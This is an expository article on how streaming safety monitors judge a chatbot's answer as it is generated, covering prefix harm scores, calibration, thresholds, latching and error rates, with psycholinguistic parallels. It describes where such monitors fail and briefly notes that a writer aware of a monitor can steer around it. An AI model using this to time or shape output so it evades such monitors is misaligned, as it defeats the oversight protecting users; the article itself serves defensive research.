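# How reliably can the harmfulness of text be predicted before the text is finished?

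## What does it mean to predict harmfulness before a text is finished?

Predicting harmfulness early means judging from the first part of a text whether the whole text will be harmful. People who moderate letters or forum posts seldom have to do this, because they receive the complete text. It became a practical problem with chatbots, which show an answer while they are still producing it, so any program that checks the answer has to judge it before it is finished.

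Suppose a sentence arrives in four steps.

1. Our neighbour
2. Our neighbour is a thief and a liar
3. Our neighbour is a thief and a liar and somebody ought to let his tyres down
4. Our neighbour is a thief and a liar and somebody ought to let his tyres down, wrote the man whom a court fined for harassment last week.

Step 1 is unobjectionable, step 2 is an insult, step 3 adds a call for petty vandalism, and step 4 turns the sentence into a news item about somebody else's words. A text's *prefix* is the part that has appeared so far. Its *final judgement* is the label, harmful or harmless, that a competent judge gives the finished text. Here the final judgement is "harmless", but if the writer had stopped at step 3, it would have been "harmful". The text would then have had an *onset*, the point where its harmful content begins, at "is a thief" or, for a judge who lets insults pass, at "somebody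 ought to". The full sentence has no onset, even though its first sixteen words are the same.

Early predictions are scored against a judgement of the finished text, but that judgement is not fully reliable, so some of a monitor's apparent errors are really disagreements between judges. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people label the same 1,050 chatbot answers; one found 161 harmful, the other 103. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of their classifier had made on standard tests. They traced 19.4% of them to wrong labels in the tests and 18.1% to disagreement about policy (some errors had two causes).

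### Text that arrives in pieces

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, produces text one *token* at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. In the notation of *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), the model generates token $t_i$ from the request and the earlier tokens $t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}$, appends it, and repeats. At each step, the rest of the answer does not exist yet. Most services pick tokens partly at random, so the same partial answer can lead to different endings.

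Most services show an answer as it is generated, which is known as *streaming*, because long answers take a while and people dislike waiting. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists streaming and a short wait for the first token among the things a safeguard must preserve to be deployable. A service that checks only complete answers must either hold each answer back until the check is over, making the user wait, or show it immediately and withdraw it if the check fails, by which time the user may have read it.

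A *guard classifier*, a separate model that only labels text as harmful or harmless, usually does the checking. Microsoft runs both the user's request and the model's answer through a set of such classifiers in its Azure service, and OpenAI offers programmers separate moderation results for the request and the output. A *streaming monitor* is a classifier that scores the text repeatedly while the model is producing it and can stop the model partway through. *FreoStream* (2026) defines it as a monitor that, at each step, takes in the request, the tokens so far and the newest token, and returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). One unsafe judgement ends the answer. The monitor need not be a separate program. In *PGuard* (2026), a single pass through the network both scores the text so far and predicts the next token.

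The hard part of predicting harmfulness early is that the monitor hasn't seen the rest of the text. OpenAI warns developers in its guide to *Streaming API responses* that streaming makes moderation harder because partial answers may be harder to evaluate. Speed is less of a problem. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) timed several monitors at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, in every case less than a mid-sized language model needed to produce one more token.

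### Three questions in place of one

Asking whether a partial answer is harmful can mean at least three things. The first is whether the text so far is already harmful, whatever comes next. Deciding this is *boundary detection*. The second is whether the finished text will be harmful, and predicting this is *forecasting*. Some monitors are designed for boundary detection and others for forecasting. The third is whether the user asked for something harmful, which anyone can assess before the model produces a token.

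Mishra and colleagues give a mild example in which a user asks, "How can I get into my neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password?" The answers to the three questions depend on what the reply contains.

| Reply so far | Is the prefix already harmful? | Will the finished text be harmful? | Was the request harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with getting into someone else's network" | No | Probably not | Yes |
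| "Sure! Here is how to get into your neighbor's Wi-Fi" | No | Very likely | Yes |
| The same reply, once it contains a working method | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The questions have different answers for the "Sure!" sentence. Nobody can break into anything with that sentence, so a strict boundary detector should let it pass, but a good forecaster should already flag a risk of harm. The opposite confusion is to give every prefix the final judgement of the whole text. As Kavumba and colleagues point out, the word "The" would then count as harmful whenever it opens a harmful text.

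Judging the request gives the earliest verdict, but it is a poor substitute for judging the reply. Mishra and colleagues put about 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models and collected 41,944 replies. The label on the prompt matched the label on the reply in 50.46% of cases, and at least 93% of the replies to prompts labelled malicious were safe. The 509 prompts that drew any harmful reply mostly did so from only one or a few models, and only 18 did so from all seven. Part of the mismatch arises because "malicious" in two of the four prompt collections meant an attempt to override the model's instructions, which is not the same as asking for something harmful. Even so, a service that refused every suspicious request to these models would mostly have blocked harmless replies.

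It can go wrong the other way round. Someone asks for a birthday toast, and the model produces a string of insults about the guest of honour. The dataset that Li and colleagues built contains 160 harmful replies to harmless prompts, next to 12,677 harmful replies to harmful ones and 6,091 harmless replies to harmful ones. (Those proportions reflect how they assembled the data, partly with a model that had no safety training, and not how often each case occurs in ordinary use.)

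### What later words can take back

Some harm is done as soon as the words are on the screen. If a reply contains a working method for getting into the neighbour's network, a closing sentence about the law doesn't undo the harm, because the reader already has the method. This is *irreversible harm*. By contrast, the sentence about the tyres was a problem at step 3 because the writer seemed to mean it, and step 4 removes that impression. Whether an author endorses an insult or quotes it, or whether a threat comes from the author or from a character in a story, is a *revisable judgement*, because later words can change it.

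Computer scientists worked out a precise version of this distinction decades ago, for programs and not for prose. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states $\sigma$, and a property $P$ as the set of runs that have it. $P$ is a *safety property* if every run that violates it does so at a definite point, after which nothing helps:

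$$\sigma \not\models P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \beta : \; \sigma_i\beta \not\models P$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the run up to step $i$ and $\beta$ is any continuation. If we treat tokens as states, "this text never gives a working break-in method" is a safety property. A *liveness property*, by contrast, is one that every partial run can still go on to satisfy. One of their examples has the form "any event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another type". The rule "every threat is eventually followed by words that disown it" has the same form, so no prefix can permanently violate it.

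They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Applied to text, any rule about acceptable writing splits into a part whose violation a monitor can detect as it happens and a part that stays undecided while the text continues. The analogy has limits. Texts end, so the second part is eventually decided too. The theory also requires the bad event to happen at an identifiable point, but it can be unclear when a text has given a "working method". Lenin and colleagues concede that the line between analytical detail and a usable procedure is sometimes contested.

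In runtime verification, the study of programs that watch other programs run, the standard monitor gives one of three verdicts while a run is unfinished. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a prefix bad if every possible continuation violates the rule, good if every continuation satisfies it, and inconclusive otherwise, in which case the monitor outputs a question mark. Bollig proves that a verdict of good or bad never needs revising. At step 3 of the tyre sentence, this monitor would output the question mark.

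Most streaming monitors on chatbots cannot return a question mark as a verdict. They compute a probability, compare it with a threshold, and either let the text continue or cut it off. In Lenin and colleagues' system the harmful verdict is *latched*, meaning that once the rule has fired, the verdict stands whatever follows. Sharma and colleagues likewise note that their classifier's decision to stop cannot be retracted. Bollig's verdicts are permanent because no continuation could change them, whereas these are permanent because the monitor prevents any continuation. The difference hardly matters when the harm is irreversible, but when later text could have changed the judgement, the monitor has predicted an ending and then prevented anyone from checking the prediction.

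How often that bet comes up depends on the policy the monitor enforces. Under the policy Lenin and colleagues use, a reply that is rude but gives no help towards anything harmful counts as safe, so the bet would not arise at step 2 of the tyre sentence. It would arise often on a forum that bans abuse.

### Counting the errors

A monitor makes a *false stop* when it halts a text that would have been judged harmless once finished, and a *miss* when it lets a harmful text run to its end. Researchers can't count false stops with certainty in live use, because the monitor has cut off the rest of the text, so they replay finished texts to it piece by piece.

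*Recall* is the share of harmful texts that the monitor stops. *Precision* is the share of the texts it stops that are harmful. *F1* combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. It falls towards zero if either does.

Precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of texts that are harmful. The multilingual version of Lenin and colleagues' monitor has a recall of 92.5% and wrongly stops 6.1% of harmless texts. The table applies these two figures to 10,000 texts at three base rates.

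| Harmful share of texts | Harmful, stopped | Harmful, missed | Harmless, stopped | Harmless, passed | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,625 | 375 | 305 | 4,695 | 94% | 0.93 |
| 16.6% | 1,536 | 124 | 509 | 7,831 | 75% | 0.83 |
| 3.66% | 339 | 27 | 588 | 9,046 | 37% | 0.52 |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows. The middle row has the base rate of the test that Lenin and colleagues actually ran, where they counted 1,482 false stops against 360 misses. The bottom row has the base rate of Mishra and colleagues' replies, and there nearly two stops in three are false. With base rate $b$, recall $R$ and false-stop rate $f$, precision is

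$$\frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)f}$$

and when $b$ is small the second term in the denominator swamps the first. To reach 90% precision at a base rate of 3.66%, this monitor would have to bring its false-stop rate down from 6.1% to about 0.4%.

For this reason, published scores should be discounted somewhat. In the six English tests that Lenin and colleagues use, between 17% and 57% of the replies are harmful. Everyday traffic surely contains far less, and even Mishra and colleagues' 3.66% comes from a collection in which about half the prompts are labelled malicious. On the other hand, test sets include many harmless texts chosen because they look dangerous, which makes them harder to classify than everyday requests. When Sharma and colleagues tried their improved classifiers on real traffic, refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points. But if one text in a thousand were harmful, then with a false-stop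 rate of 0.38% and the same recall of 92.5%, about four in five stops would still be false.

Precision also depends on the threshold, which a single precision figure doesn't show. A strict threshold produces few stops, most of them correct, while a lax one produces more stops and more mistakes. The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) averages precision over the whole range of recall as the threshold moves. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the base rate, so scores should be compared with that rate. Mishra and colleagues retrained Llama Guard, a guard classifier from Meta, on their data and got an AUPRC of 0.885 when it read the request and the full reply. With the reply withheld, it scored 0.052, barely better than guessing, since 3.56% of replies in the test data were harmful. Four other classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 from the request alone, so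 the request carries some information about whether the reply will be harmful, but not enough to predict it reliably.

None of these measures accounts for when a monitor stops a reply. A monitor that stops a reply after the working method has appeared still gets full credit for recall, but if the harm is irreversible, stopping that late is no better than missing it. Kavumba and colleagues therefore count late stops separately. Of 813 harmful replies, their largest monitor stopped 92.6% by the end of the sentence in which the harm began, stopped another 2.5% after that, and missed 4.9%. Its F1 on this test is 97.5 out of 100, but every reply in the set is harmful, so false stops were impossible and precision was bound to be perfect.

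## How good could the best possible early predictor be?

Even the best possible early predictor would make mistakes, because the words that decide whether a text is harmful may not have been written yet. The minimum error rate depends on the texts, and no monitor can beat it, however large or well trained it is.

Suppose a predictor knew, for every prefix, exactly how often texts that begin that way turn out to be harmful. After $t$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, its score would be

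$$V_t = P(\text{final judgement is harmful} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

This is the *ideal prefix score*. Nobody can compute it exactly for real text, but Kavumba and colleagues train their monitor to approximate it from sampled continuations of the prefix, called rollouts.

Suppose the sentence about the neighbour so far reads "Our neighbour is a thief and a liar and somebody ought to let his tyres down", and the text can go on in 20 equally likely ways. In 14 of them the writer means it, and the finished text is harmful. In the other six, the words turn out to be somebody else's or the writer takes them back. So $V_t = 14/20 = 0.7$. The best guess is "harmful", which is wrong 30% of the time. A bigger model would do no better, because all 20 texts are identical up to this point.

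### The error floor

The best guess is always the likelier verdict, so the chance of error at a given prefix is the smaller of $V_t$ and $1 - V_t$. Averaging over prefixes gives the lowest error rate that any predictor can reach after $t$ tokens:

$$e_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\min(V_t,\, 1 - V_t)\right]$$

Statisticians call this kind of limit the *Bayes error*. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) applied the same formula to standard image tests and found that the best classifiers had little or no room left to improve.

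A low minimum error rate doesn't always mean that a monitor can catch harmful replies. Before the first token, a predictor whose only input is the reply has only the base rate of harm to go on, which was 3.66% for the replies that Mishra and colleagues collected. The lowest possible error rate at that point is also 3.66%, and a monitor achieves it by calling every reply harmless and never stopping any.

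On average, the floor cannot rise as text arrives, because a predictor that has read one more token can always ignore it and do as well as before. Usually it can do better. Suppose that the next token after "tyres down" is a full stop in 12 of the 20 continuations, 11 of them harmful, and a comma in the other eight, three of them harmful. The best guess is "harmful" after the full stop, with one error in 12, and "harmless" after the comma, with three errors in eight. The total is four errors in 20, so the floor drops from 30% to 20%. But a text that continues with the comma has become harder to judge, because its chance of error has risen from 30% to 37.5%.

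Some tokens don't make the best guess any more accurate. If the next token had split the 20 continuations into two groups of ten, with eight harmful in one and six in the other, the best guess would have been "harmful" for both groups and would still have been wrong six times in 20.

### Why the ideal score has no trend

In the example the score moves from 0.7 to either 11/12 or 3/8. Weighted by how often each happens, the new scores average

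$$\frac{12}{20}\cdot\frac{11}{12} + \frac{8}{20}\cdot\frac{3}{8} = \frac{14}{20} = 0.7$$

which is where the score started. This is no accident of the numbers. The continuations are the same 20 texts before and after the token, only sorted into two groups, and sorting them doesn't change how many are harmful. In symbols, $\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t] = V_t$. A quantity with this property is a *martingale*, like a gambler's money in a fair game. If anyone could tell from the prefix that the score was about to rise on average, the score should have been higher already.

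The score still moves, and ends at 0 or 1 once the text is complete. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, show that the sum of the squared changes in the score averages $V_0(1 - V_0)$ over many texts. They used this to check live forecasts of who would win basketball games, and they treat a larger total as a sign of a faulty forecast.

The same check works for a monitor. At a base rate of 3.66%, the squared changes in its score over a text should add up to about 0.035 on average. A score that jumps from 0.1 to 0.6 at one token and drops back at the next adds 0.5 to that sum, so at most about 7% of texts should contain such a jump. If a monitor's score does this in a fifth of all texts, it is changing too much in response to individual words.

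A score is *calibrated* if, among texts that score 0.7, 70% turn out harmful, and likewise for every other value. Checking calibration separately at each position doesn't establish that a series of scores on the same text is calibrated as a whole. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) proves that the series is calibrated as a whole exactly when the scores, followed by the outcome, form a martingale. Roughly, each new score has to use everything that went into the earlier ones. A monitor that reads only the latest paragraph could be calibrated at every paragraph and still fail this test, because its score doesn't take into account a threat made earlier in the text.

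### How often a calibrated monitor can stop

If a monitor's score is calibrated in this stronger sense, and the monitor stops a text as soon as the score reaches a threshold $c$, two guarantees follow.

The score is the true chance that a text will turn out harmful, and every stopped text had a score of at least $c$ when it was stopped. So at least a fraction $c$ of the stopped texts would have turned out harmful.

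There is also a limit on how many texts the monitor stops. Because the score is a martingale, its average over all texts is still $V_0$ if we read it at the moment of stopping, or at the end for texts that run to completion. (This is the optional stopping theorem: no rule for leaving a fair game makes it profitable on average.) If $s$ is the share of texts stopped, those texts contribute at least $c \cdot s$ to the average, and the rest contribute at least zero. Therefore

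$$V_0 \ge c \cdot s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \le \frac{V_0}{c}$$

With $V_0$ = 3.66% and $c$ = 0.7, the monitor stops at most 5.2% of texts. At least 70% of those stops are correct, so false stops affect at most 1.6% of all texts. The multilingual monitor in the earlier table would stop 9.3% of texts at this base rate, so its threshold doesn't correspond to a calibrated probability of 0.7.

The limit on $s$ is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in the 1930s. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes it as an extension of Markov's inequality from a single moment to all moments at once. The limit doesn't depend on the number of checks, so a monitor with a calibrated score can check after every token without exceeding 5.2%.

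The true figure is usually lower, because the score can jump past the threshold. If one word takes the score from 0.5 to 0.95, the monitor stops at 0.95 rather than at the threshold of 0.7. If the monitor uses the ideal score and also checks the finished text, the share of texts it stops is exactly $V_0$ divided by the average score at the moment of stopping. An average of 0.9 would give 4.1%. Such a monitor also catches every harmful text, because each one scores 1 by its last word. But neither guarantee limits how late the stops come.

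### Where the guarantees fail

Both guarantees hold only if the score is calibrated, and a score between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily a probability. If only 40% of the texts that a monitor scores at 0.7 or above end up harmful, a threshold of 0.7 guarantees at most 40% precision. A boundary detector's score can be accurate and still not meet this requirement, because it doesn't predict how the text will end.

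Calibration can also fail when the writer changes, because $V_t$ depends on how texts tend to continue, and different writers continue the same words differently. Among the seven language models that Mishra and colleagues tested, the share of harmful replies ranged from 1.5% for one of the Qwen models to 6.19% for one of the Gemma models. Suppose developers calibrate a score on the Gemma model's replies and then use it on the Qwen model's. If the two models' harmful replies look alike, and so do their harmless ones, only the base rates differ. By Bayes' rule, a Qwen reply that scores 0.7 then has a 35% chance of being harmful, rather than 70%.

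The argument also assumes that the continuation doesn't depend on the score. A writer who knows about the monitor can choose the next words with it in mind, and then no fixed probability describes what comes next. The score can also influence people for the better. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) mentions ConvoWizard, a tool that shows people in an online discussion how likely it is to end in personal attacks. If a warning of 0.7 persuades everybody to calm down, the tool has worked as intended, even though its forecast will look wrong afterwards.

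### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the monitor has to decide now, once and for all, whether to stop a text or let it through. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false stop and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. Stopping costs $(1 - V_t)\,C_F$ on average and letting the text through costs $V_t\,C_M$, so stopping is cheaper when

$$V_t > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

The table gives this threshold for four views of the costs, with the two guarantees at a base rate of 3.66%.

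| Relative cost | Threshold | Share of stops that are right | Share of texts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is 9 times as bad | 0.1 | at least 10% | at most 36.6% |
| Equal | 0.5 | at least 50% | at most 7.3% |
| A false stop is 2⅓ times as bad | 0.7 | at least 70% | at most 5.2% |
| A false stop is 9 times as bad | 0.9 | at least 90% | at most 4.1% |

An operator who picks a threshold of 0.7 because it seems prudent is in effect treating cutting off a harmless text as more than twice as bad as letting a harmful one through. That may be reasonable for insults but is hard to defend for a usable break-in method, so a single threshold for every kind of harm is probably a mistake.

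### Stopping now or waiting

A monitor can usually also keep reading before it decides. Choosing when to stop reading and act is an *optimal stopping* problem. In the tyre example with equal losses of 1, stopping at once gives an average loss of 0.3. If the monitor can read one more token before deciding, the average loss falls to 0.2, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay itself adds a loss of less than 0.1.

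If a miss is instead nine times as bad as a false stop, the threshold is 0.1. The monitor would then stop the text whether the extra token is a full stop (score 0.92) or a comma (0.375), so waiting for that token delays the stop with no benefit. More text is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. A monitor that guards against severe harm will therefore often have no reason to wait, even when the text's ending is still quite uncertain.

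With many tokens to come, the same comparison applies at each step. Let $L_t$ be the lowest expected cost from token $t$ onwards and $d_t$ the cost of letting one more token appear. Before the end of the text,

$$L_t = \min\left\{(1 - V_t)\,C_F,\;\; d_t + \mathbb{E}[L_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t]\right\}$$

An insult that the writer may disown in a later clause has a small $d_t$. In a set of instructions, $d_t$ jumps at the token that makes them usable, so the monitor should stop the text before that token if it can.

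The best-known rule of this kind is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. An inspector takes measurements one at a time to decide between two hypotheses. After each one, the inspector computes how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other, accepts a hypothesis if the ratio passes an upper or lower limit, and otherwise measures again. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, note that this gives optimal decision times, but only if the measurements are independent draws from one distribution. Words in a sentence don't meet that condition. Extensions to dependent data exist, but their guarantees apply as the series grows infinitely long, so they guarantee little for a reply of 200 words. The test also assumes that the answer is fixed before the first measurement, as it is when an inspector checks whether a batch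 of light bulbs is good. When a language model picks its words at random, the ending of a text may not be determined until it is written.

Early classification of time series is a closer match. Researchers try to classify a recording, such as a heartbeat, before it is complete, and they add a penalty for delay to the penalty for error, as above. Renault and colleagues call a rule *myopic* if it uses only the current score, as a fixed threshold does. Anticipatory rules use complete past recordings to estimate whether waiting is likely to be worthwhile. Their survey finds that simple baselines, including a plain confidence threshold, often do surprisingly well, although one would expect anticipatory rules to do better.

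Some researchers doubt that early classification makes sense. Wu, Der and Keogh (2021), in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, imagine a program that detects the spoken words "cat" and "dog" and reacts as early as it can. It would raise false alarms on words that begin the same way, such as "Cathy", "dogmatic" and "catechism". They argue that retracting the alarms later doesn't help, because the point of an early alarm is to act on it, and that waiting until one is sure is just ordinary classification. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, replied that the critics had misunderstood parts of the problem.

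A program trained only on recordings of "cat" and "dog" will score "cat" near 1 after the first sound. A program trained on ordinary speech would give a much lower score, because so many other words begin the same way. The false alarms therefore come from unrepresentative training data, not from early classification itself. But the critics are right that the more accurate score might stay low until the word was over, which would make early prediction impossible. Insults and threats also have many innocent continuations, in news reports, court records and novels, and a monitor trained without these examples will raise the same kind of false alarm.

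How much does waiting help in practice? Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, studied debates on the forum Change My View, where the task is to raise an alarm before a personal attack occurs. Nine volunteers read 84 discussions one comment at a time. In their second round they wrongly flagged 15.6% of the discussions that stayed civil, against 36.2% for the best model, at similar overall accuracy, though they caught fewer of the attacks. They weren't simply more cautious: on average they raised the alarm when the model's score stood at 0.61, while the model waited for 0.72. They seem to have been better at picking the moment. The model's score fell straight after 61% of its own alarms, but after only 24% of the volunteers'. (Both figures leave out cases where the next comment was the attack itself, so they overstate how often tension subsided.)

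Kim and colleagues then let the model delay its alarm. Whenever its score crossed the threshold, another model wrote ten possible next comments, and the system postponed the alarm if more than seven of them brought the score back down. False alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% of civil discussions and accuracy stayed at 70.9%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 76.1% to 68.4%. Raising the threshold to get the same false alarm rate would have caught 66.8% of attacks. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without simulated comments, which raised the share of attacks caught by 1.6 percentage points.

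### Latching a noisy score

Real scores contain errors, and a latched verdict makes any error that pushes the score over the threshold permanent. Suppose a harmless text has an ideal score far below the threshold, but each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an error. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false stop after $n$ checks is $1 - 0.999^n$. That is 0.1% after one check, 9.5% after 100 and 39% after 500, a fairly ordinary number of tokens for a chatbot's answer. Errors at neighbouring tokens are surely related, since the monitor reads almost the same text each time, so the real growth will be slower. But with a latched verdict, extra checks can only add false stops.

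This doesn't contradict the earlier result that a calibrated monitor can check any number of times, because that result relies on the score being a martingale, which has no predictable falls. A score that an error has pushed up will probably fall at the next check. Calibrating the score separately at each check won't fix this because, as Wilkinson and Ferro explain, the later score doesn't use all the information behind the earlier one.

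Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one unsafe prediction before flagging a text. In most of their tests, Kavumba and colleagues count a reply as unsafe only after two unsafe predictions in a row. If errors were independent, this would cut the 39% to about 0.05% and delay detection by one token. The reduction is smaller if errors are related. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines the false-alarm rate as the chance that any score in a safe text crosses the threshold, and sets the threshold to control that rate, using labelled examples that resemble the texts in live use.

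Some monitors use scores that never fall as the text continues. *TRACE* (2026) describes a monitor called Kelp, whose streaming score is the highest probability so far, while TRACE's own score is a cumulative risk. A calibrated forecast of how a text will end is a martingale, and a martingale that never falls must stay constant, so neither score can be such a forecast.

Tran and colleagues tested 13 models on the Change My View task, where scoring usually latches, meaning that a model's first alarm counts as its final answer. They checked whether the model's score had dropped back below the threshold by the end of the discussion. For Gemma2 9B, the most accurate model, this had happened after a false alarm in 8.4% of all discussions and after a correct one in 6.6%. Since half of the discussions ended in an attack, the model had in effect withdrawn about half of its false alarms and a sixth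 of its correct ones. Some of those false alarms were errors in the score and others were accurate readings of a quarrel that then cooled down, but the measure does not separate the two. For all 13 models, withdrawing the alarm would have corrected more verdicts than it spoiled, with a net gain of 0.4 to 4.9 percentage points.

### When the judges disagree

So far we have treated the final judgement as a fact determined by the complete text. In tests it is a label that somebody chose, and when competent judges disagree, the error floor stays above zero even for a predictor that has read the whole text. For example, if 80% of them would call a finished text harmful and the test records the opinion of one of them, the best prediction is wrong 20% of the time.

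Disagreement between two judges gives a rough minimum for the error rate of even the best predictor. When they differ, any prediction contradicts one of them, so if the recorded label is equally likely to come from either, the error rate must be at least half their rate of disagreement. The two annotators in the study by Mishra and colleagues differed on 7.4% of replies, so no predictor could agree with such labels more than 96.3% of the time. A classifier that scored higher would probably have picked up one annotator's habits or the peculiarities of the test set, and would not be a better judge of harm.

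Most tests keep only one label per text, which hides disagreement between judges. Ishida and colleagues show that estimating the floor from the share of judges who chose each label gives a biased result when there are few judges. For the text that divides judges 80 to 20, the true floor is 20%, but two judges per text would give an average estimate of 16%, because they often agree. With only one judge, no disagreement can appear, so the estimate is always zero and all of the monitor's errors seem avoidable.

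## How much do readers understand before a sentence ends?

Readers and listeners also receive a text one word at a time, and they fit each word into an interpretation as soon as it arrives. Psychologists who study language call this *incremental comprehension*. Sometimes the interpretation turns out to be wrong and they have to revise it, as in garden-path sentences, whose opening suggests a reading that later words rule out.

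### Looking at the cake too early

An eye tracker records where a person is looking, hundreds of times a second. People who hear a sentence while looking at a picture tend to look at whatever the sentence is about, so their gaze shows what they have understood at each point in the sentence.

Altmann and Kamide (1999), in *Incremental interpretation at verbs*, showed 24 students 16 scenes. In one, a boy sat on the floor with a birthday cake, a toy train, a toy car and a balloon around him. Some students heard "The boy will eat the cake" and the others heard "The boy will move the cake". The boy could have moved any of these things, but only the cake was edible. The students had to judge whether each sentence could apply to its picture. In a second experiment, 24 other students had no task and were told not to pay the sentences any particular attention.

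| | After "eat" | After "move" |
|---|---|---|
| With a task: looked at the cake before the word "cake" began | 54% | 38% |
| With a task: average first look at the cake | 85 ms before the word | 127 ms after its start |
| No task: looked at the cake before the word "cake" began | 32% | 18% |
| No task: average first look at the cake | 291 ms after its start | 536 ms after its start |

Many listeners looked at the cake after hearing only the verb. By some estimates an eye movement takes up to 200 milliseconds to prepare, so they must have picked out the cake even earlier. Many people, though fewer, also looked at it early after "move", probably because it was a good guess even without a helpful verb. When 50 other people completed fragments such as "the boy will move the", they named the target object about twice as often as any one of the others. When listeners had no task, their first look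 at the object came, on average, after its name had begun, whichever verb they heard. The picture also left only a handful of possible endings, and a reader of an unfinished text has no such picture.

Another method, *self-paced reading*, uses only text. The reader presses a key to bring up each new word, and a computer times each press. In one variant, the reader also says at each word whether the text still makes sense. Altmann and Kamide describe an experiment by Altmann that used this variant, with passages such as "Andrea wrote a card for the politician. She sent a little rattle". On 30% of trials, readers said at "rattle" that the text had stopped making sense, compared with 5% when the card was for an infant. They must have assumed that the rattle was for the politician before reading who would get it. The sentence could still have continued sensibly with "to his baby", so if a monitor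 made the same judgment, we would call it a false stop.

### The N400

Electrodes on the scalp pick up small changes in voltage from the brain. The response to a single word is usually hard to distinguish from other brain activity, so researchers align the recordings to the moment each word appears and average them over many words of the same kind.

Kutas and Hillyard (1980), in *Reading Senseless Sentences*, showed each participant 160 seven-word sentences at one word per second. For two groups, a random quarter of the sentences ended in a word that didn't fit. Eleven people read mildly odd endings, such as "He took a sip from the waterfall", and 12 others read very odd ones, such as "He took a sip from the transmitter". The odd words produced a negative wave in the readers' EEG, called the *N400* because it peaked at about 400 milliseconds, after beginning at about 250. It was larger for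 the very odd endings, and all 12 people who read those had it. Another nine people read sentences that made sense but sometimes ended in a word in larger type. That word produced a series of positive waves and no N400, so surprise alone doesn't produce an N400.

A reader who reacts to "transmitter" within a quarter of a second must already have understood "He took a sip from the". It is harder to tell whether the reader had also predicted a drink, because the brain wave comes after the odd word and might reflect either a failed prediction or just the difficulty of fitting the word into the sentence.

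### Surprisal

How unexpected a word is can be put as a number. The *surprisal* of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

$$S(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. If half the people who begin "I take coffee with cream and" continue with "sugar", then "sugar" has a surprisal of 1 bit. A word with a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming next has a surprisal of 10 bits.

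Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, proposed that surprisal measures how hard a word is to process. In this theory, a reader holds many possible analyses of the sentence at once, and processing a word means discarding the analyses it rules out. Levy (2008), in *Expectation-Based Syntactic Comprehension*, derived the same formula from a theory in which the reader assigns a probability to every possible analysis and updates them all at each word. The size of that update, measured as relative entropy, equals the word's surprisal.

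The tyre sentence from the last section shows why. After "tyres down" there were 20 equally likely continuations, and a full stop came next in 12 of them. Once the full stop appears, the probability of each of those 12 rises from 1/20 to 1/12. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. That ratio is 20/12 for all 12 continuations, so the average is $\log_2(20/12) = 0.74$ bits, which is also the surprisal of the full stop. The comma, which came next in the other eight, has a surprisal of 1.32 bits.

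The same arithmetic limits how far one word can move an ideal harm score. Fourteen of the 20 continuations were harmful, so the score was 0.70. If the next word occurs in 19 of the 20, it rules out only one, and the score can only move to 13/19 (0.68) or 14/19 (0.74). If a monitor's score jumps at a highly predictable word, the score was therefore wrong either before the word or after it. A very surprising word doesn't have to move the score, because it may have no bearing on harm.

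Surprisal predicts brain responses to some extent. In *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations* (2026), Meng, Zhang and colleagues compared surprisal values from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with the brain responses of 33 readers. The N400, one of these responses, grew by about 0.12 microvolts with each extra bit of surprisal.

### Do readers predict exact words?

DeLong, Urbach and Kutas (2005), in *Probabilistic Word Pre-Activation during Language Comprehension*, used the difference between "a" and "an" to test whether readers predict a word before it appears. Most people would finish "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly" with "a kite", but some readers saw "an airplane". Because "an" means the same as "a", it should cause difficulty only for a reader who already expects a word that begins with a consonant. DeLong and colleagues reported that the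 N400 at the article was larger the less people expected that article. This suggested that readers had predicted "kite", including its first sound.

In *Large-Scale Replication Study Reveals a Limit on Probabilistic Prediction in Language Comprehension*, Nieuwland and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 people. Unexpected nouns again produced a larger N400, but the articles had no reliable effect. Further analysis suggested that the articles might have some effect, but probably one far smaller than DeLong and colleagues had reported. In reply, Urbach, DeLong and colleagues (2020) pooled three of their own experiments in *An exploratory data analysis of word form prediction* and found a small effect at the article, which they still attribute to the prediction of word forms.

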